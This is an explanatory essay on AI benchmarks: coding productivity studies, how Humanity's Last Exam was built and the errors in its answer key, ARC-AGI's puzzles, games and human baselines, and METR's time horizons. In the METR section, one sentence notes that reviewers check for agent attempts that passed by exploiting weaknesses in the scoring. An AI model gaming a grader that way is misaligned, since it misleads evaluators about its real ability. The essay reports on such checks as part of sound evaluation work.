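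Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1, a simple version with equal weights is

output = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace human effort, is 0.25 (so ρ = −3). If the amount of code rises by 140% and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 23%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%. The full model has several stages, and AI can help with the later ones too, but output is still limited because somebody has to review, test and release the software.

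More software doesn't guarantee more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

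### How the results fit together

The 19% slowdown and the doubling of pull requests differ partly because of when and where people used AI. In the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the larger gains came with heavier use. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and that 12% may have been due to chance. Becker and colleagues' trial took place in mature projects, with tools that many participants were still learning, so one would expect at most a small benefit there based on these figures.

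Time per task can also rise while the number of finished tasks goes up. Suppose a developer normally finishes a task in 60 minutes. With three agents working at once, each task might take 90 minutes from start to finish, but the developer completes three in that time instead of one and a half. A trial that measured time per task would show a 50% slowdown, while a count of pull requests would show twice the output.

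The 30% rise in releases may understate what users gained. One release can contain a single pull request or several hundred, so a team could merge twice as many improvements without releasing more often. Counts of code probably overstate the gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a big effect but far less than eight times.

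None of these studies directly tested whether models with higher SWE-bench scores raise productivity more. He and colleagues came closest by checking whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of their colleagues after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. They found no clear extra gain after any of the three. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and better models may have helped everyone at once, so the study could have missed a real effect.

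## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

Unlike the tasks in SWE-bench, which are bugs that users happened to report, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen because leading AI models got them wrong. This makes the scores harder to interpret than those of an ordinary exam.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. They wanted a harder test because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, remained useful a little longer, but Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index of model intelligence in September because the best models had saturated it.

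### How the exam was built

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the process. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author. Each question needed a short, definite answer that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer.

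Humanity's Last Exam tested each question on AI models before experts reviewed it. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to two models related to o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding options. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the authors improve these and reduced them to about 6,000, from which organizers and experts chose the final set. They kept some questions private to check later whether models had merely memorized the public ones.

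An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that announced the test, describes 3,000 questions. The organizers later removed some that had errors or were easy to look up. These are the scores on the final 2,500:

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (questions without images) | No | 8.5% |
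| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

Scores have continued to rise. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the questions without images. In *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, Voss (2026) reports 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, and newer models may well do better.

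### What the filter does to a score

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the questions that existing models answer wrongly. Suppose two models each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and whether one gets a question right is unrelated to whether the other does. A benchmark-builder keeps only the 400 questions the first model gets wrong. The first model now scores 0%, while the second answers about 240 of the 400 correctly and scores about 60%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the second model was far better, even though the two are equally able.

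Real models are trained on similar text and tend to miss the same questions. If the second model could answer 480 of the 600 questions the first model got right, it could answer only 120 of the other 400 and would score 30%. So a new model's score depends on how many of the original questions it can answer and on how different it is from the models used to filter them.

Different models seem to have made many of the same mistakes on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were not used to filter the questions but scored about the same as o1, which was. If their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the models in the filter, they should have scored much higher. This suggests that the filter mostly found questions that were hard for language models of that period in general, and that most of the later rise to 25% and then 40% was real improvement. However, *Humanity's Last Exam*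 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 13.4% for the small reasoning model o3-mini, well ahead of o1, and some of that lead may exist only because o1 was in the filter.

Chance also affects the scores, because a model that misses a question once may get it right the next time. Suppose the first model always gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right, never gets 300 right, and gets the other 200 right half the time. On its first attempt it gets 600. The 400 it misses are the 300 hopeless questions and 100 on which it was unlucky. If it tries those 400 again, it gets about 50 right and scores 12.5%, with no change in the model at all. In general,

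expected score on the kept questions = Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of getting a question right on one attempt, and both sums run over all the original questions. The formula gives zero only if the model is completely consistent.

This is how GPT-4o could score 2.7% even though it had already failed every exact-answer question on the exam. Multiple-choice questions add more luck. They make up 24% of the exam, so a program that guessed at random on them and got everything else wrong could score up to 24/5, or 4.8%. Three of the models in the table scored less. The *Nature* paper warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. In a forum post, sweenesm, who submitted two questions on materials science, suggested running the multiple-choice part many times with slightly different wording to reduce the effect of luck.

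The filter also distorts how overconfident the models seem. Models taking the exam must state their confidence in every answer, and most were far more confident than they were accurate. Suppose the first model in the example had said it was 60% sure of each of its 1,000 answers. Its confidence would match its accuracy on the full set, but it would look badly overconfident on the 400 questions that the filter kept, because it got all of them wrong.

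### ANLI, an earlier test written to fool models

Yixin Nie and colleagues had published a more aggressive version of the method in 2020. Their benchmark, Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), tests whether a model can tell if one statement is consistent with another text. According to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, they built it in three rounds. In each round, they trained a language model on all the questions from earlier rounds and asked people to write new questions that fooled it. A trick that worked in the first round, such as a misleading "nobody", was less likely to work in the second, because the model had since learned from it.

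On ANLI, even the largest version of GPT-3 had only just begun to do better than guessing, although smaller versions had already made steady progress on most other kinds of test. Finnveden hadn't expected this and attributed it to the way people had written the questions. They had written them to fool a different model, so this explanation works only if GPT-3 shared that model's weaknesses. That is plausible, since both were transformers (the standard design for language models) trained on large amounts of text. But GPT-3 had also failed a test of judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and those questions weren't written to fool a model, so it may just have been poor at comparing texts.

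### Errors in the answer key

If an expert submits a question with an incorrect official answer and the models all answer correctly, the software marks them wrong and the question passes the filter as a hard one.

Zhai and colleagues found a question in the exam that could easily have got in this way. It concerns speculative decoding, a trick for speeding up language models. A fast "draft" model proposes each next word, and a slower "target" model accepts it with probability

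r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to that word. The question asks how often the target accepts the draft's words if both are the same model. The two probabilities are then equal, so r is exactly 1. The official answer was that the rate is less than 1, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Those differences do occur, but a model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked down for it.

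Even a small share of wrong official answers among the submissions can become a large share of the exam. If the official answer was wrong in just 5% of the 70,000 attempts, nearly all of those 3,500 attempts would pass the screening by models and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to the reviewers. This is only a rough illustration, because many attempts were probably reworded versions of the same question. Screening with stronger models makes the problem worse, because they eliminate more of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones.

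Reviewers were poorly placed to catch these errors because Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, Scale AI offered a bounty to anyone who reported a serious error. The organizers also had students from leading American universities work through two samples of 200 questions, fixing problems after each round. The organizers estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions.

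FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, got a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions with a literature-searching AI agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

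In reply, the exam's makers cite a review of biology, chemistry and health questions that found about 18% disagreement. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, and they think FutureHouse's method was close to that. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can't easily look them up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points are fair for answers with no support in the literature, but less convincing for answers that the literature contradicts.

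Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up about three-quarters of the exam, but they weren't necessarily wrong. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and many of the uncertain questions were in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team couldn't settle the answer.

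Their results allow an estimate of how many errors affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on all the text-only questions and 38.04 points on those where the team had changed the question or the official answer. If nothing else changed, the corrected questions make up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95/38.04). That is close to FutureHouse's figure and well above 15.4%.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Corrected questions only, before | Corrected questions only, after |
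|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that the team left alone, so the corrected ones were easier for it. They may have passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. However, the team used models' answers to help find errors and sometimes to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned towards the models' answers, its scores on the corrected questions are too high.

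The errors made little difference to the ranking. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list stayed in the same order after the corrections, except that one tie was broken. The errors matter more for judging how much models can still improve. If 26% of the answers are faulty, the original exam has a noise ceiling of around 74%, and a model that scores 47% is closer to the top than it looks. Voss says that human experts are still more than 40 points ahead of the best model, which would put them above 87%. That is higher than even the 85% ceiling that the organizers' estimate implies, and the *Nature* paper reports no human baseline.

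### Expert knowledge or obscure facts

One reason to take a high score seriously is the exam's breadth. It covers more than 100 subjects, and nobody could answer half of the questions unaided. Most questions are not multiple choice, so guessing contributes little to a score of 40% or more. The filter would also have removed any question that the models of 2024 could answer with a shortcut. The mathematics questions often require several steps of reasoning, and a model that can solve many of them would be useful to a mathematician who needs a specific calculation.

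A correct answer to the question about hummingbird tendons is harder to interpret. A person who knows the number is almost certainly an expert on bird anatomy, but a model may know it from one sentence in one paper. In 2020, Finnveden worried that repeatedly filtering for difficulty might leave researchers with narrow tests of things that models find unusually hard but that rarely come up in real life. Some of the exam fits that description, since its guidelines allowed questions about trivia and local customs as long as the models failed them.

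A filter can also make the same generation of models look nearly perfect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related prompts. An employer might care more about those failures than about the tendon question, because a bookkeeper who miscounts one invoice in 30 causes trouble every week.

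Phan and colleagues claim less for the exam than its name suggests. They write in *Nature* that a high score on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They thought it might be the last academic exam that models need to take, but far from the last benchmark.

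That seems about right, though nobody has supplied the human baseline needed to support the claim about expert-level performance. The exam gives a model a precise question and a guarantee that a short answer exists. Researchers usually have neither, and must decide which question is worth a year of work and whether a surprising result is a discovery or an experimental error. A similar problem arises in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

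## ARC-AGI: measuring intelligence with unfamiliar puzzles

Many of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard because very few people have the necessary knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test that required almost no knowledge, so that anyone who did well on it must have worked out the answers on the spot. He introduced one, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI systems took about five years to do well on it, and about six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3, which was released in March 2026.

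### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's argument starts with chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need most of human reasoning to play chess well, because people use planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of these abilities, and its methods were useful only for similar board games.

Chollet concluded that developers can give a program skill at a known task without making it better at learning. They can build in the knowledge, as the designers of chess programs did, or supply enormous amounts of training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and repeats the stored response. With enough data from any one video game, it could master that game but would fail at a different one. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat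 top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but within days of the public getting access, players below championship level had found reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. To compare two systems fairly, we have to account for their prior knowledge, how much experience they get with each task, and the difficulty of generalization, meaning how far the task goes beyond anything they have met before. If both start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. By this definition, someone who learns to keep a shop's books in a week shows more intelligence than someone who needs a year, provided the faster learner didn't already know accounting.

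Chollet didn't present this as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses sympathy for it but also doubt that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. An ARC-AGI-1 score is only the percentage of puzzles solved, so the test's design has to control for knowledge and experience.

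### A grid puzzle

The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words or arrows.

In each one, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

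```
Example 1, before and after

0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0        0 1 1 1 0
0 1 0 1 0        0 1 2 1 0
0 1 1 1 0        0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Example 2, before and after

0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 1 0 1    1 1 1 0 1 0 1
1 0 1 0 1 0 1    1 2 1 0 1 0 1
1 1 1 0 1 1 1    1 1 1 0 1 1 1

Test

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0
1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0
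```

From the first example alone, the rule might be to paint the centre of the grid red. The second example rules that out and shows that the U-shape stays unchanged, which suggests that red fills any space completely enclosed by blue. In the test grid, the left shape encloses two squares and the right one is open, so the third row becomes `1 2 2 1 0 1 0 0 0`. A program that had only stored the picture of a small ring with a red centre would get this wrong.

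Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organizers keep the puzzles for official scoring private, so a model can't recall the answers. Each puzzle gives only two or three examples, which is far too few for ordinary training.

Language models did terribly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Much simpler programs did better. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, the winner of the first competition in 2020 got about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes how competitors reached 53.5% in 2024 with test-time training, which means training a model further while it takes the test. A middling score was therefore never good evidence of intelligence, though a low score was good evidence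 that a system couldn't do this kind of puzzle.

### OpenAI's o3 and the price of a score

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of 100 hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

The cheaper run used six samples, or attempts, per puzzle and cost $26 a puzzle by ARC Prize's current estimate. The expensive run used 1,024 samples and cost $4,560 a puzzle. It solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

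These dollar figures are uncertain because o3 wasn't on sale yet. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported that running the cheaper version on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677. ARC Prize now gives $66,772 for the same run because it switched to the prices of a later OpenAI model. The relative amount of computing is more reliable, and it varies widely between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that costs differed more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

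OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was allowed, since the training puzzles are there for developers to use and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize didn't test a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post about ARC Prize's results, reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low reasoning setting. The drop could be due to less computation, less training on puzzles or other changes.

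### ARC-AGI-2 and the meaning of "human level"

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, explains why ARC-AGI-2 isn't easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, even though ARC Prize's leaderboard gives the human score as 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The 98% was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A separate study of 1,729 online workers found an average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, where even the cheaper version of o3 scored 82.8%. So in 2024, o3 was already well above an average online worker but below a very good puzzle-solver.

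The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 means only that, for each puzzle, at least two people solved some part of it within two tries. It's possible that no individual has ever scored 100%. About nine or ten of the 407 participants attempted each puzzle. On the puzzles used to score AI models, an average of 4.8 people succeeded, which puts the average participant at about 53%. ARC Prize's website lists 60%, but it isn't clear for which puzzles.

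Chance also helps puzzles to pass this kind of check. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and nine people try it. The probability that at least two succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ = 26%

So about a quarter of the puzzles that eight people in nine fail would still count as solvable by humans. But the average of 53% may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they had an incentive to give up quickly on hard puzzles. Some puzzles are also deliberately ambiguous, and a careful person can give a reasonable answer that isn't the official one.

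The date at which AI reached "human level" depends on the comparison chosen. GPT-5.2 roughly matched the average participant with 52.9%, at $1.90 a puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later scored 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an entry called Fields Model won this year's competition with 91.25%. Two years after o3, this kind of puzzle-solving no longer requires an extraordinary budget. The competition limits hardware, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours, without internet access.

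### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, the Foundation takes the people who finished it and uses the median number of moves they needed as the baseline, h. If a model finishes the level in a moves, its score for the level is

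S = (h / a)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that takes twice the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 25% / 15, or about 17%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

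ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could attempt each game only once. Most games were tried by about ten people each, and at least two had to finish a game for it to qualify. ARC Prize again gives the human score as 100%. But its table of results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

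| Test | Stated human score | What it means | Ordinary participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score | 64% on average (public puzzles) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each puzzle | About 53% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people finished each game, and the median finisher sets the baseline for moves | Finished 42% of attempts (public games) |

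A forum user called momom2 complained that the metric guarantees people a high score and penalizes anything below human level. The complaint has some merit. Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 moves. The baseline is 12, so the slowest finisher would score 16%, and the five who didn't finish would score zero. The average for all ten would be about 40%, although "human level" is 100%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in three times the baseline number of moves, would score 0.7%.

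When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). By July the best verified score was still only 7.78%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI emphasized the higher score when it announced the model, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them get the same interface. The 99.9% seems fairer for comparing the model with people,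 since the human participants didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or $342 a game. People cost $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. If they finish 42% of attempts, each finished game costs about $35, and probably more for the harder hidden games. Astra was perhaps ten times as expensive as people. Unlike with o3, spending more didn't lead to a better score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 35.2% for $50,000 with reasoning off, presumably because it wasted more moves without reasoning.

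Newer models have improved on these results. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The best competition entry, which had to run offline on limited hardware, got 72.56%.

### Adaptation, search or practice

Chollet thinks o3 was adapting to new problems. His main evidence is that developers made language models vastly bigger between 2019 and 2024, but the models' ARC-AGI-1 scores barely changed. He infers that o3's jump came from something other than more stored knowledge. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, which would let it combine what it knew in new ways.

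Others were less impressed by a search on that scale. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* cites researcher Toby Ord's comment that o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get its best score. Chollet's definition doesn't clearly count against this, because it measures how efficiently a system uses prior knowledge and experience, not computing. People also search when they solve puzzles. The worry is that a fairly mindless search might be enough. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using a search program with no neural network, which costs $0.000035 a puzzle. They see this as a sign that the program has some fluid intelligence, but it could equally mean that some of the puzzles don't require much.

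Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious problem for Chollet's interpretation. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Few of the test puzzles will then be unfamiliar to the model, even if none of them have leaked. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both grid-puzzle tests, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers.

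This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge helped. Practice alone can achieve a lot, though. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on nothing but ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet wrote in 2019 that people shouldn't use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. If we took that rule literally, we couldn't interpret most recent scores on the grid puzzles as measures of intelligence.

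Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of adaptation. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, and a player has to discover their rules by experimenting. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its own compact notation for the rules and objects in each game. At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on large numbers of similar home-made games, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Even then, beating most human finishers on an unseen game requires a lot of learning during the game.

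Researchers also disagree about why the earlier models failed. People see coloured shapes, while a language model normally gets each frame of a game as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation disagrees because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a better harness without changing the input format. But that harness let the model write code to select and transform what it had seen, so it may have helped by making the numbers easier to read. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

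A harness can greatly raise scores on games its designers have seen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 99% on the public games using existing Claude models. Their harness has the models write each game's rules as a program and test it. The Foundation doesn't accept public-set scores as evidence of progress, because the designers may have built in what they knew about the games. Even so, the result suggests that the models already had some of the ability when official scores were in single digits, and that those scores were low partly because of poor elicitation.

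A model that really adapts to these games might still lack general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 even though programmers were already using it for paid work.

### Replacing a beaten test

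ARC Prize has twice replaced its test with a harder one and is planning to do so again, so people could complain that the standard for intelligence moves whenever AI meets it. The Foundation accepts part of this complaint, saying that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target".

Chollet's defence is that he never promised that a system which passed would be AGI. He repeated this when he announced o3's results, and wrote that the process should end when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived. The timing also supports him, because work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, long before o3's results on the original. And if developers can train on endless imitations of a test, it needs replacing for the same reason that examiners don't set the same paper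 every year.

This is a reasonable answer, but it means that failing the tests is stronger evidence against AGI than passing them is for it. ARC Prize published its human results for ARC-AGI-3 with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra's score removes that evidence without proving that we have AGI, and anyone persuaded by the low scores in March should have been noticeably less confident by September that we don't. ARC Prize does call Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization.

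The rule also depends on the tasks being easy for ordinary people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, describes all versions as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but human participants failed about half of their attempts on ARC-AGI-2 and more than half on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The description may fit ARC-AGI-4 even less well. Faisal reports that this version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. If most people can't do its tasks either, a low score would still show something that AI lacks, but by Chollet's rule it wouldn't be a reason to deny that AGI has arrived.

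## METR's time horizons: measuring AI by how long people take

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model against the number of moves people need. METR instead measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR also used this measure in its study of SWE-bench patches. In March 2025, it plotted the time horizons of models released since 2019 and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months. The plot soon became one of the best-known pieces of evidence about how fast AI is improving.

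Time horizons are appealing partly because everyone understands hours, while a score of 80% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. A scale in hours can also fit models of very different abilities, whereas a benchmark can't show much further progress once models score near the top. METR puts GPT-4 at about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released three years later, at about 12 hours. But these estimates are less precise than they sound, and they apply to a narrower range of work.

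### From timed people to a curve

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none in the January 2026 suite take longer than 30 hours.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task against the clock and averages the successful times. An AI agent then attempts the same task, usually six to eight times, and passes or fails each time. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In a March 2026 note on its assumptions, METR gives an equation that is equivalent to

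odds of success = (h / t)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is the time the task takes people. METR fits h and k to each model's results. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 24 minutes. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, and two hours is five times 24 minutes, so 5^k = 4 and k is about 0.86. The curve then predicts 64% success on one-hour tasks, 23% on eight-hour tasks and 7% on forty-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles to four hours and k stays the same, success on eight-hour tasks rises only from 23% to 36%.

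A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours by METR's first estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on GPT-5 for some tasks of this length, but would need to know more than the time horizon to identify them.

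These are some of METR's estimates on its January 2026 suite:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
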